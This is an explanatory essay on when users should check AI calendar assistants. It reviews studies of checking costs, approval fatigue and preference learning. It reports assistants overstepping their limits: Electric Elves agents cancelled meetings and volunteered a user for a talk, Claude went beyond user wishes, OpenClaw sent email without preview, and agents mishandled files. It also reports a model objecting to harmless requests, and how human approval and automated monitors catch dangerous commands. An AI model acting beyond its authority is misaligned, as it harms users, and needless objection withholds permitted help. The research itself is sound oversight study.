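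The time an assistant saves depends on how long checking takes relative to doing the task. Instruction and checking take Helen 2.5 minutes of the original four, so no assistant, however accurate, can make her more than 1.6 times as fast while she checks everything. Lijo applies the same reasoning to GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI systems on professional tasks. OpenAI announced that leading models could do these tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. Lijo calculates that the time experts need to review the work limits the speedup from GPT-5 to 3.6 times. The GDPval paper reports an actual speedup of between 1.12 and 1.39 times once experts have also redone the failures. Models newer than GPT-5, which dates from 2025, fail less often, but they don't raise the 3.6 limit unless their work is also quicker to review.

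Delegating a long task doesn't always save time, either. Lijo reanalysed a study by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025 than without them. Those tools are now well out of date, but the study is a reminder that step 1 can fail in practice as well as in theory.

Some kinds of error take longer to check for than others. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* assumes that obvious errors take little effort to find and that deeper ones take progressively more, because the checker has to redo the work or consult somebody else. Helen can spot a double booking at a glance, but she can't tell whether she would rather have seen her colleague before the client without thinking through the decision she meant to delegate.

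She can spend less time checking small tasks by reviewing them together. Suppose that 1.5 of the two minutes go to interrupting other work and remembering what her week looks like, and half a minute goes to the answer itself. If she reviews ten answers in one sitting, she spends the 1.5 minutes only once, and the average check takes 0.65 minutes. At a 2% error rate, she then saves 2.64 minutes per invitation with checking, almost as much as the 2.7 she would save without it. At 10%, she saves 1.81 minutes, compared with 0.46 if she checks each answer separately. Step 2 fails here, although the tasks are as small and routine as before.

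Reviewing in batches delays either the replies or the corrections. If the assistant holds its answers for Helen's review at five o'clock, a client who wrote at nine gets no reply all day. If the answers go out first, she finds the errors after other people have acted on them, and fixing one takes longer. If a fix takes 20 minutes instead of three, the time she saves at the 10% error rate falls from 1.81 minutes back to 0.45. Reviewing in batches therefore suits invitations for next month better than invitations for this afternoon.

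For tasks with many steps, users can also check the work at some points along the way. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people supervise AI agents on tasks such as booking travel and filling an online shopping basket. Seven disliked checking only at the end, when an early mistake might have spoiled everything after it. Constant checking didn't appeal either. One participant said that if it came to checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself."

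When something went wrong, the participants typically confirmed the error, traced it through the agent's steps, corrected it and had the agent redo the rest. Zhou and colleagues built a model that estimates how long each of these stages takes and places checks where they minimise the total time. In a second study with 48 people, these intermediate checks cut the time to finish a task by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of the participants preferred them. The comparison doesn't include doing the task without an agent or not checking at all. It does show that checking more often can save time by stopping errors from spreading to later steps. Helen's invitations take only one step, so errors can't spread in this way.

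### Acting, asking and doing nothing

Helen's policies so far treat all invitations of a given kind the same way. An assistant that could estimate its own chance of being right might do better by acting when confident and asking when unsure. Eric Horvitz worked out the rule for this in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) for LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that added scheduling help to Outlook.

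When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. Horvitz trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment, which the user could correct before saving. If it couldn't work out the day, it opened the calendar at the most likely week.

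The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, meaning the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each one is. Suppose that a right action saves Helen three minutes, a wrong one costs 60 and a question costs half a minute. Doing nothing leaves her where she was. If p is the probability that the action is right, the options are worth, in minutes:

- acting: 3p − 60(1 − p)
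- asking: 3p − 0.5
- doing nothing: 0

If the assistant asks first, Helen approves the action only if it is right, and answering takes her half a minute either way. Asking is therefore better than doing nothing when 3p exceeds 0.5, which means a probability above 16.7%. Acting without asking is better than asking only when 60(1 − p) is less than 0.5, which means a probability above 99.2%. Between these two thresholds, the assistant should ask.

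If a wrong action wastes five minutes instead of 60, the upper threshold drops to 90%. A wrong reply to a client might waste 60 minutes, and a wrong tentative entry in Helen's own calendar might waste five. An assistant that is right 95% of the time should therefore ask before sending the reply but make the entry without asking. LookOut's mistakes usually did little harm, since they seldom did anything worse than open an unwanted window on the user's screen. Reducing the time lost to each error can increase an assistant's autonomy as much as making errors less frequent.

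Questions can also be too disruptive. If Helen is deep in a report and loses two minutes to an interruption, asking is best only when the assistant is between 66.7% and 96.7% sure she wants the action. If she would lose more than about 2.9 minutes, asking is never the best option, and the assistant should act when it is more than 95.2% sure and otherwise leave the matter to her. Horvitz studied how long people looked at a message before they were ready for help with it. The time grew with the length of the message, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with longer messages. Users could also set the values or the thresholds themselves.

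The weak point in this calculation is p, because a threshold of 99.2% is useful only if the assistant can tell 99% from 95%. Suppose it acts because it puts its confidence at 99.5%, when its real chance of being right is 95%. Acting then loses Helen 0.15 minutes on average, whereas asking would have saved her 2.35. The school run is a harder case because it isn't in her calendar. Thursday afternoon looks empty apart from the client, so an assistant might confidently offer the colleague 3:30, and nothing in the data would give it reason to doubt that choice. Calculating expected utility wouldn't correct the mistake, because the calculation relies on the assistant's own estimate of its chance of being right.

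That weakness is an argument for the cruder rules in most products now on sale, which make the assistant ask before certain kinds of action, such as sending an email, however confident it is. Such rules will interrupt Helen over replies she would have approved immediately, but they don't rely on the assistant to know when it is likely to be wrong.

Researchers are now applying Horvitz's approach to language models. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have a model compare what it could gain from an answer with the effort the question demands of the user. They tested this on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned confidence thresholds, by the widest margin when questions demanded a lot of effort. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) scores a question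 by how far the answer moves the model's probabilities towards what the user really wants. It also describes LLM agents' ability to notice missing information and ask for it as still underdeveloped. Neither paper's results come from calendar tasks, where much of the missing information was never written down.

Zhou and colleagues point out that Horvitz's model covers one decision at a time. If an assistant settles a meeting over five emails and gets each one right 98% of the time, it gets all five right only about 90% of the time. An assistant that judged each email separately could find each one safe enough to send, yet take a risk over the whole exchange that Helen would not have accepted. The model also assumes that somebody answers when the assistant asks. In 2000, a research office in California had a case where nobody did.

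### Electric Elves

Electric Elves was a system of personal assistants at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) report in *Electric Elves* that almost a dozen of these assistants ran continually for seven months, each representing one person in the office. The researchers called each assistant Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. An earlier paper by Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, also titled *Electric Elves*, describes how Friday tracked its user through calendar entries, computer activity, infrared signals inside the building and GPS outside it. Friday ordered lunch and helped choose speakers for research meetings. Its hardest regular job was deciding what to do when its user seemed likely to be late for a meeting.

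Friday could ask the user, tell the other participants whether the user was coming, delay the meeting or cancel it. The user usually knew best, but asking took time, and the others might already be in the room. Researchers call this problem adjustable autonomy. A system has to vary how much it decides for itself and work out when to hand a decision to a person or take one back.

In *DON'T CANCEL MY BARCELONA TRIP*, Scerri, Tambe and colleagues (2000) wrote that asking users about everything would overwhelm them with requests about trivial decisions. Their assistant, Friday, instead learned from its user's past choices what to do about a late arrival and whether to ask first. Five people tried this for two weeks, and the paper gives results for two of them. One user's assistant stopped making mistakes after ten meetings, and that user gave it full autonomy. The other user handled late arrivals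 differently from one meeting to the next. That user's assistant kept making mistakes, and the user did not let it make any decisions alone.

In wider use, Friday caused problems when it handed decisions to its user, as it had learned to do, and then waited indefinitely for an answer. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, report that colleagues turned up at the meeting room and wasted their time because no answer came. The researchers therefore had Friday act on its own best guess if the user hadn't replied within five minutes.

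This helped, but once the system was running around the clock it led to what the researchers call "dramatic failures". Milind Tambe's assistant cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had drawn too general a rule from its training examples. David Pynadath's assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. Another assistant postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It had learned its rule correctly, but the rule didn't account for the nuisance to everyone else. Tambe's assistant also volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give.

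A fixed time limit fails partly because people take very different lengths of time to answer. Users at their desks replied in five minutes on average, but users away from their desks, whom Friday reached on a Palm handheld, took an hour. If reply times follow the pattern that Scerri and colleagues assume, about 63% of people at their desks would answer within five minutes, but only about 8% of people with a Palm would.

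The five-minute limit was also the same whatever was at stake. Acting after five minutes is reasonable if the assistant's guess is nearly as good as the user's answer, as it might be for an informal chat between two colleagues. It is a poor policy when the user's judgement is far better and a mistake would be serious, as with the division director.

The remedy was to plan a series of moves in advance, which could pass control back and forth between assistant and user. Friday could also delay a meeting to give the user more time to answer. In one plan that Chalupsky and colleagues describe, Friday asks the user what to do if the user hasn't arrived five minutes before the start. It waits for a reply until five minutes after the start. If there is still no sign of the user, it delays the meeting by 15 minutes without permission. The delay inconveniences people, but it does much less harm than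 a wrong cancellation.

Friday chose a plan based on how good each party's decision was likely to be, how soon the user would probably reply, how much waiting would burden the others, and how disruptive it would be to change the arrangements. The researchers used a Markov decision process, a mathematical method for finding the best sequence of actions when the result of each is uncertain. Because the method accounts for later consequences, it can identify one long delay as better than a string of short ones. The researchers also increased the penalty for repeatedly delaying the same meeting and effectively ruled out a fourth delay.

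Scerri and colleagues scored several plans for a small meeting with the user in the office. Deciding at once scored 14.8. Asking and waiting indefinitely scored −277, because the penalty for keeping people waiting kept growing. Asking first and deciding later if no reply came scored 41.9, and delaying the meeting before deciding raised that only to 42.05. The units are arbitrary and the researchers chose the inputs, but the ranking explains why their first version did so badly. A different plan scored best for other meetings and locations.

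Their calculations also qualify the lesson from Horvitz. In his model, making a mistake more harmful always favors asking over acting. When the researchers raised the value of colleagues' time in theirs, Friday asked more often up to a point and then less often, because with a roomful of people waiting, even a rather poor decision could be better than a good one that came too late. Helen's assistant would face this problem if the client wanted an answer within ten minutes while Helen was on a plane. It might do best to send a holding reply asking for an hour, which would serve the same purpose as Friday's 15-minute delay.

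Published reports give different counts of the meetings Electric Elves handled. Scerri and colleagues write of nearly 700 monitored meetings over the seven months. Chalupsky and colleagues give 1,128, of which 285 were rescheduled. The assistants made 230 of those changes without a person deciding, and the other 55 were made by hand. Scerri and colleagues report that the new version never repeated the earlier disasters, and that its remaining mistakes were mostly handing a decision to the user a few minutes too soon.

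The evidence is limited because the people who judged the system had built it and were among its users, and they don't give an error rate for the 230 automatic changes. Handling lateness is also easier than managing Helen's Thursday, since Friday had sensors to locate its user and only a few possible moves. Still, the office came to leave most decisions about lateness to software, and the improvement came largely from better judgement about when to ask and how long to wait.

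Some users also began arriving at meetings a minute or two early, in case Friday treated them as late and postponed the meeting. None of the formulas above includes this burden.

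## Whether approving each step is effective supervision

The argument about trust treats supervision as the safe alternative. Step 4 requires good evidence before Helen leaves her assistant unchecked, but no step requires evidence that her checks would catch its mistakes. The calculation for her invitations was based on an assumption that she catches four errors in five. Researchers who have watched people check AI assistants mostly report much lower rates.

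### Plausible plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an AI assistant for everyday tasks and varied how far they could intervene. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old, and acted in a simulation, so no real money moved. It first wrote a numbered plan, then turned each main step into an action such as a payment or a booking.

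The researchers recruited participants online, in four groups of about 60. In the first group, the assistant planned and acted alone. People in the second group could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. Those in the third could not edit the plan, but they reviewed each action and could approve it, send it back with a comment or choose a different one. The fourth group could both edit the plan and review each action. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan, and later the execution, to produce a correct outcome.

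| Task | Assistant's plan | Trusted the plan | Right result, user not involved | Right result, user involved in both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | flawed | 89% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | flawed | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| TV repair appointment | flawed | 90% | 44% | 52% |
| Weekday alarms | sound | 94% | 95% | 82% |
| Return flight | sound | 87% | 98% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | sound | 81% | 6% | 22% |

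In the group that could not intervene (third column), an average of 86% trusted a flawed plan and 87% trusted a sound one, so their trust barely depended on the plan's quality. He and colleagues call trust calibrated when someone trusts a sound plan or distrusts a flawed one. A person who trusted every plan would score 50% on this measure, and all four groups averaged 50% or 51%. The measure is fair on the currency task, where the assistant never got the right result from its original plan, but harsh on the credit card task, where the flawed plan usually led to the right result anyway.

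In that task the user wanted two exchanges. The plan put both into one step, but the assistant could take only one action per step, so it left one out. A tutorial had explained this rule, but only 10% to 13% of the people who could edit the plan ended up with the right result. The plans were tidy and covered most of what the user had asked for, which may be why so few people looked for a gap. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement."

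Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 edited at least one, and 114 of the 124 who could change actions did so. But editing lowered the average quality of all three sound plans, and the drop was largest for the alarm task. Reviewing individual actions helped most with the trip to Japan, where the assistant tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. Still, more than three-quarters of the people who reviewed every action on that task ended up with a wrong result.

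Across the six tasks, the result was right 56% of the time when people were fully involved and 54% when they were not involved, a difference that could easily be chance. Taking part also required more mental effort and left people less confident, without making them any better at telling right results from wrong ones. People with more experience of automated assistants were slightly worse at telling the two apart (a correlation of −0.195).

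The study's three tasks with flawed plans were also the three that people in a pilot study had rated riskier, so the results don't show how participants would have treated a flawed plan for something trivial. Newer models would also make fewer of these mistakes. But a calendar plan such as "accept the client at 2:30 and offer the colleague 3:30" looks just as tidy as the plans that misled these participants.

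### Unnoticed assumptions

A careful reader could have found the flaw in the currency plan, but other mistakes come from assumptions the assistant makes as it works. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked twelve employees of a large technology firm to try Magentic-UI, an assistant that browses the web. It shows every step with screenshots and waits for approval before doing anything irreversible.

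One task was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common error, in six attempts, was that the assistant couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the right answer. Washington State residents pay a different price, but only two participants noticed that the assistant had assumed the family lived outside the state. Another participant saw that the assistant wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

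The researchers then asked twelve people to judge finished answers. People recognized wrong answers 39% of the time when they saw a flowchart of the assistant's steps, and 65% of the time when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the assistant's assumptions. The two formats came with different tasks, so the gap is only suggestive. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the assistant's process looked reasonable.

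In a final study, also with twelve people, a new interface built around that list helped them find errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations. It barely improved their accuracy (0.18), and when they missed an error, it made them more confident that the answer was right (0.85). With so few people, these estimates are rough, but they suggest that a review screen shouldn't be judged by how comfortable people feel with it.

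Such a list would help Helen only if it included the right assumption. An assistant that has no information about the school run can't write "assumes that nobody needs collecting from school". It could write "assumes that you are free whenever your calendar is empty", which might remind her of the pickup the first time she reads it, but she would probably skip it by the fiftieth time.

### What a 93% approval rate means

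For a long time, Claude Code, Anthropic's assistant for programmers, asked users for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate can mean that the proposals are good or that nobody is reading them. Suppose three users each review 100 proposals and reject seven. The first user faced seven bad proposals and rejected all seven. The second faced 27 bad proposals and approved 20 of them. The third faced seven bad proposals, approved them all, and rejected seven harmless ones. All three have an approval rate of 93%, but only the first supervised well.

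Anthropic suspects that many users click through prompts without reading them, though it grants that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes users as having to pursue their own goal while also judging whether each action is accurate, safe and appropriate, and what it might lead to. Repeated prompts then bring on "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. However, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents. They may read plans more carefully than single commands, but a plan is also easier to dislike, since a user can turn down a sound one simply because they prefer another approach.

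*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports, from a preliminary study of 12 people, that users often don't realise their oversight has lapsed, so asking them how well they check isn't enough. To tell whether users approve actions because the proposals are good or because they aren't paying attention, somebody has to know which proposals were bad. An independent reviewer could carefully check a sample of approved actions, or an experimenter could plant errors and count how many of them users catch.

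Anthropic tested step-by-step approval by planting a dangerous command among the steps people were asked to approve. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen had changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers caught the dangerous command 13.6% of the time.

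An automated check, in which a second AI model reviews each command, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers stopped only six that the model let through. The danger was therefore mostly apparent from the command and its context, and the testers either didn't look or didn't understand what they saw. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue would explain that decline, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the hastier ones.

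There is reason to be cautious about the 13.6%, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and so had little to lose, and because Anthropic published the result while announcing that the automated check would become the default. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic also found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But an AI model graded the sessions, and people who approve commands by hand may do different work from people who don't. In its earlier post, Anthropic reported that the automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and said that the check doesn't replace careful human review when the stakes are high.

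Helen understands her calendar better than a hired tester understands a stranger's code, so she would probably catch more mistakes. But if she did no better than the testers, a two-minute check would never be worthwhile on the figures used earlier. She would save more by not checking an assistant that errs less than 8.75% of the time, and she should answer the invitations herself if it errs more often.

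### Which actions people want to approve

If people can't give every prompt their full attention, it matters which actions they most want to check beforehand. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science undergraduates complete five tasks with OpenClaw, using invented documents and a test email account. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the assistant and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

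| Task | Privacy risk | Stakes | Reversible | Trust | Wanted to approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | low | low | yes | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | moderate | moderate | no | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | low | moderate | yes | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | low | low | yes | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | moderate | high | no | 3.80 | 2.40 |

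The students wanted to approve the email far more than any other task, with an effect size (r) above 0.75 in each comparison (researchers usually call 0.5 large). They also trusted the assistant least with the email. The difference in trust between the email and the schedule could be due to chance, but the differences between the email and the other three tasks had effect sizes of 0.57 to 0.64. Across all five tasks, the students agreed with one another more about what they wanted to approve (a Kendall's W of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about how much they trusted the assistant (0.20).

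All 20 students objected that OpenClaw had sent the email without showing it to them first. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning that the user thinks the assistant did the work acceptably but regrets that it acted without permission. One student felt this way even though they had told OpenClaw to send the email once it was written, because they might have wanted to add or remove something after seeing the draft. Eight students were surprised that OpenClaw had saved their schedule as a file without telling them, although the schedule itself was useful.

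Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others, but not because of high stakes alone. They admit that their study can't separate the possible causes. Everyone did the tasks in the same order. The table lists the assignment check as irreversible, but OpenClaw only identified the right file, and the student still had to submit it. The email also got the lowest rating for success (3.70, against at least 4.30 for the others), so some of the distrust may have been about the writing.

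Even so, the students' complaint suggests that people may want to approve messages for reasons that have little to do with catching errors. Helen may want to see every message to the client before it goes out because it goes out in her name, even if she never finds anything to correct. That is reasonable, but it doesn't mean she would notice a mistake. The students' ratings don't show how well they would have checked messages either, because they never had a preview.

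People who can choose what to delegate don't always avoid delegating the riskier actions. For *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) built a small website for managing posts and users, and had 73 undergraduates carry out 16 tasks on it. Of these, 23 worked by hand, 25 could also ask an AI assistant to do any of the tasks, and 25 were told to use the assistant as much as possible.

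The students sent the assistant an average of 0.39 messages per task for both reading and deleting, 0.35 for creating and 0.25 for updating. The researchers had expected people to use it more for reading than for deleting, but the differences between task types could be due to chance (p = 0.086). About half the variation in use came from differences between people, some of whom hardly used the assistant even when told to rely on it. The assistant reduced clicks but saved no measurable time. Tasks took an average of 46.6 seconds in the group told to rely on it, 51.9 in the group free to choose and 48.2 by hand.

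Dizon and colleagues treat the result on risk as inconclusive, because counting messages can't show whether people worded deletion requests more carefully. Deleting a record from an experimental website is also less worrying than emailing a professor. They still recommend building previews and confirmations into the assistant, since designers can't assume users will be more careful with destructive actions.

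Their result fits an older survey by Lubars and Tan (2019), *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, which collected 992 usable responses about 100 tasks, years before anyone could buy an assistant like Helen's. Willingness to delegate correlated most strongly with trust and did not correlate significantly with risk. Lubars and Tan defined trust mainly as a belief that the AI could do the task reliably and would protect the person's interests. On average, respondents didn't prefer full automation for any task. People can have this kind of trust without good evidence, as happened with the currency plan, so their willingness to delegate is a poor guide to what they can safely leave unchecked.

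### What an approval can catch

Approval works best when the mistake is visible in the prompt and the prompts are rare enough for the user to read them. Suppose Helen's assistant asks her to approve three messages a week, all to important clients, and shows the full text and recipient's name for each. She has a good chance of spotting the wrong client's name or a meeting at 2:30 in the morning. The testers caught a low share of mistakes late in their sessions, which is a reason to keep prompts few, and the students' ratings suggest using them for messages to other people. None of these studies tested such a scheme on a calendar, so the evidence for it is indirect.

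Approval prompts can also omit information that even an attentive user needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, which people may do more often as they gain experience. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine even to a careful user, because the prompt doesn't show the script's contents.

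A calendar assistant might ask Helen, "Accept client meeting, Thursday, 2:30 to 3:30?" The prompt doesn't mention the school run, but Helen knows about that and may remember it. She can't allow for travel, though, if only the assistant has read the client's email, which puts the meeting at an office 40 minutes away. She could open the email, but if she did that for every invitation, she would be doing the job herself. Including the address in the prompt would help, but the assistant would first have to recognise that the address matters, and if it did, it might not have proposed accepting.

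Checking an assistant through its prompts already involves some trust in it, because Helen relies on it to show her what she needs to know. Step 4 requires evidence only when she stops checking, but she also needs some reason to think that her checks work. If step 6 is right that AI assistants need constant checking, a user who clicks "approve" all day isn't providing it. For the tasks where step 6 holds, the sceptic should advise Helen either to look at the original emails and her own week before she approves anything, or to do those tasks herself.

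## Whether AI assistants can learn what a user would choose

Step 6 holds for a task if an assistant left alone with it would make too many mistakes. Some mistakes come from serving somebody else's interests, and others from incompetence. It makes sense to examine competence first, because Helen can't leave a choice to even a faithful assistant if it doesn't know what she would choose.

Assistants have little trouble with a calendar when the user says exactly what to do. In *ScheduleMe*, Wijerathne, Nimasha and colleagues (2025) built a calendar assistant on GPT-4o mini, a small and now old OpenAI model. They gave it 20 English commands to schedule, edit or delete events or check whether a time was free, and it carried out all 20 correctly. It did worse in the other five languages they tried, with a low of 13 out of 20 in Chinese. Twenty people who then used it on test calendars reported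 that 92% of their tasks succeeded and rated their trust in it at 4.3 out of 5.

A command such as "move my dentist's appointment to Friday at ten" leaves the assistant nothing to decide. The steps for rearranging Helen's Thursday are just as simple, but the right ones depend on the school run and on how she ranks the client against the colleague, which she may not know until she has to choose. An assistant might learn her ranking by watching what she decides. It could learn about the school run only indirectly, for example by noticing that she never accepts a meeting at half past three on a Thursday.

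### A year of conflicting invitations

*PEARL* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can learn such a ranking. Its benchmark, CalConflictBench, simulates a year in the calendars of ten invented people in two invented organisations. To make the calendars realistic, the researchers interviewed people in universities and technology companies and studied real calendars and organisation charts. For each role, such as laboratory head or software engineer, they listed the usual meetings, the common reasons for missing one, and a weighted set of priorities, such as meeting deadlines or looking after staff. These priorities, which are hidden from the model, determine which meeting the person would attend.

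Each year contains 104 decisions. In the main test, the model must accept exactly one of five overlapping meetings in each decision. It sees the subject, time and attendees of each meeting, the organisation chart, and the user's 20 most recent decisions, so it soon sees what the user would have chosen in the conflicts it has just handled. A model that chose at random would be wrong 80% of the time.

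One of the invented users is James Carter, a doctoral student. At around half past two he has a meeting to plan the day's experiments, an equipment calibration check, a session on a data-processing script, a reading group and a workshop on writing résumés. The benchmark's answer is the calibration check, because faulty equipment could spoil the coming experiments and because his earlier choices favoured such work over routine meetings. A real student might attend the reading group as well, since it starts at 2:38 and the calibration check ends at 2:40, so he would be only two minutes late.

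GPT-5 chose wrongly in 35% of decisions, which is far better than guessing, but it hardly improved with experience. Its error rate fell by only 9% between the first and last quarters of the year, from roughly 39% to 35%. Most of its success therefore seems to come from general knowledge it had from the start about which meetings matter. Qwen3-30B-Think, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, also chose wrongly in 35% of decisions, but its error rate fell by 16%, more than that of any other model in the test. When Li and colleagues instructed a model to reason in writing and review past decisions before choosing, it erred in 40% of decisions, and its error rate rose during the year.

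GPT-5 also ranked the five meetings, and its scores imply that when its first choice was wrong, the right meeting was on average about third on its list. If an assistant like this asked Helen to pick between its top two, it would often leave out the one she wanted.

The 35% error rate on CalConflictBench supports step 6 for conflicts but not for the whole calendar, because the benchmark consists entirely of conflicts and most invitations don't clash with anything. On the figures used earlier, Helen should answer invitations herself if the assistant gets more than about 14.4% of them wrong. Suppose one in ten of her invitations causes a conflict, and the assistant handles the other nine perfectly. Its overall error rate is then 3.5%, and leaving it unchecked saves her an average of 2.1 minutes per invitation. She saves about 3.1 minutes per invitation if it passes every conflict to her and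 deals with the rest alone. Helen also usually faces fewer than five overlapping meetings, and in tests with a smaller model, errors became less common as the number of overlapping meetings fell.

This division of labour works only for conflicts that the assistant recognises, which rules out any clash with the school run.

Even when a private commitment is in the calendar, a model may misjudge its importance. In one case, the user had to choose between a doctor's appointment and a meeting about a moderately serious technical incident. GPT-5 chose the appointment, while Qwen3-32B chose the meeting on the grounds that people can generally reschedule a medical visit. Li and colleagues think Qwen3-32B gave too much weight to the business risk and overlooked that nobody else could go to the appointment for the user. An assistant that knew about the school run could make a similar mistake by treating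 it as an errand that can wait.

### Training a model to learn preferences

Li and colleagues then tried to train a model to do better. They started with Qwen3-4B, a small model that anyone can download, and gave it a list of up to ten short statements about the user's priorities. The model could read and rewrite the list before each decision. For James Carter, the list might include a statement that he puts experiments ahead of routine meetings.

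The researchers trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and adjusts it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model earned points for giving a valid answer, choosing the right meeting, ranking that meeting near the top and using the list. Using the list earned more early in each simulated run, because the model had little evidence about the user and needed to collect more, while the ranking earned more later. They call the trained system PEARL.

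| Version of Qwen3-4B | Wrong decisions over the year | Change in error rate, first quarter to last |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45% | up 2.9% |
| Untrained, with the list | 41% | down 4.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, no list | 27% | down 32.5% |
| PEARL | 12% | down 76.1% |

The list helped little without training, so the model had to learn what to write on it and how to use it. Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model on past conflicts and their right answers, helped considerably more. PEARL made 55% fewer mistakes than the fine-tuned version, but that version had no list, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of reinforcement learning from that of the list.

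PEARL made about a third as many mistakes as GPT-5, which is strong evidence that the poor results on this test don't reflect a fixed limit of language models. If PEARL's error rate fell evenly, it would have gone from about 19% in the first quarter of the year to about 5% in the last. By her own figures, Helen would settle conflicts herself at first, then let the assistant settle them while she checked, and leave them to the assistant by the end of the year. She would still have to make or correct the decisions while the assistant learned, because it learns from them.

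PEARL may do less well with a real user such as Helen, whose priorities didn't come from a program. Li and colleagues used the same program to produce the test calendars and the training calendars, which were for 40 invented people. PEARL may therefore have learnt how that program assigns priorities to a laboratory head, as well as how to work out what an unfamiliar person wants.

### Facts outside the invitation

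An assistant could know Helen's priorities perfectly and still not know about the school run. Other constraints are recorded somewhere, perhaps in an old email about something else, and the assistant has to realise that they matter. Kim, Jang and Kim (2026) tested whether assistants can do this in *PACE*, using 3,249 ordinary requests from invented users. Each user has about 2,000 stored facts, and on average four of them determine whether a request makes sense. In one case, the user asks to register for an exam at seven in the evening. Separate facts show that a workshop ends at 6:10, that the user then has to collect identity documents from a hotel, and that the exam centre is 45 minutes away.

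The researchers first gave small models every stored fact about the user. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini still accepted 35% of the requests it should have turned down. When it received only the relevant facts, it accepted 20%, so finding those facts was only part of the difficulty. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, given every fact, wrongly accepted only 18%, but it also gave the wrong answer to 18% of the harmless requests, compared with 4% for GPT-5.4-mini. An assistant that objects too readily brings back the interruptions Helen wanted to avoid by delegating.

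Larger models have trouble with unstated preferences too. In *VitaBench 2.0*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models arrange deliveries, restaurant visits and travel for 56 invented users whose tastes appeared only in their past conversations and purchases. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, attempted each task four times. It succeeded in 50% of its attempts, with at least one success on 66% of tasks and four on 34%. So a user who has seen such an assistant handle a task well can't assume it would do so again.

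Some of these failures persisted when Chen and colleagues told the models what the users preferred. Anthropic's models then averaged only 51%. A common mistake was choosing whatever was popular or highly rated instead of what the user liked. An assistant would make the same kind of mistake if it put Helen's client first because clients usually come first.

The models did worst on tasks that required them to identify a missing fact and then ask for it or look it up. Anthropic's models averaged 27% on those tasks, compared with 46% on the others. Suppose Helen had told her assistant, "No late meetings on days when I collect my son." Her preference would be clear, but the assistant would have to ask which days she meant before applying it.

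Evidence is mixed on whether a longer history with a user helps an assistant. *LifeSim* (2026) reports that as the conversation history grew, models continued to satisfy users' stated intentions but got worse at satisfying unstated ones. *π-Bench* (2026) reports that previous work with the same user helped assistants recognise unstated wishes in later tasks. Both could be true, because a longer history contains more evidence about what the user wants but also more irrelevant material. In CalConflictBench, showing a model more of the user's past decisions did not consistently improve its results.

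### Arranging meetings with other assistants

While CalConflictBench has a single assistant accept or decline meetings with nobody replying, *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) has five assistants arrange meetings together. Each of the five manages one person's calendar, which the others can't see. Five meetings come in one after another, each for three of the five people, and the assistants exchange messages to find a time. The calendars have 16 slots and start 60% to 100% full, so someone often has to move an errand or an earlier meeting, and some entries can't be moved. A meeting counts as placed only if it is in the same slot in all three participants' calendars and no earlier meeting has been left at different times in different people's calendars.

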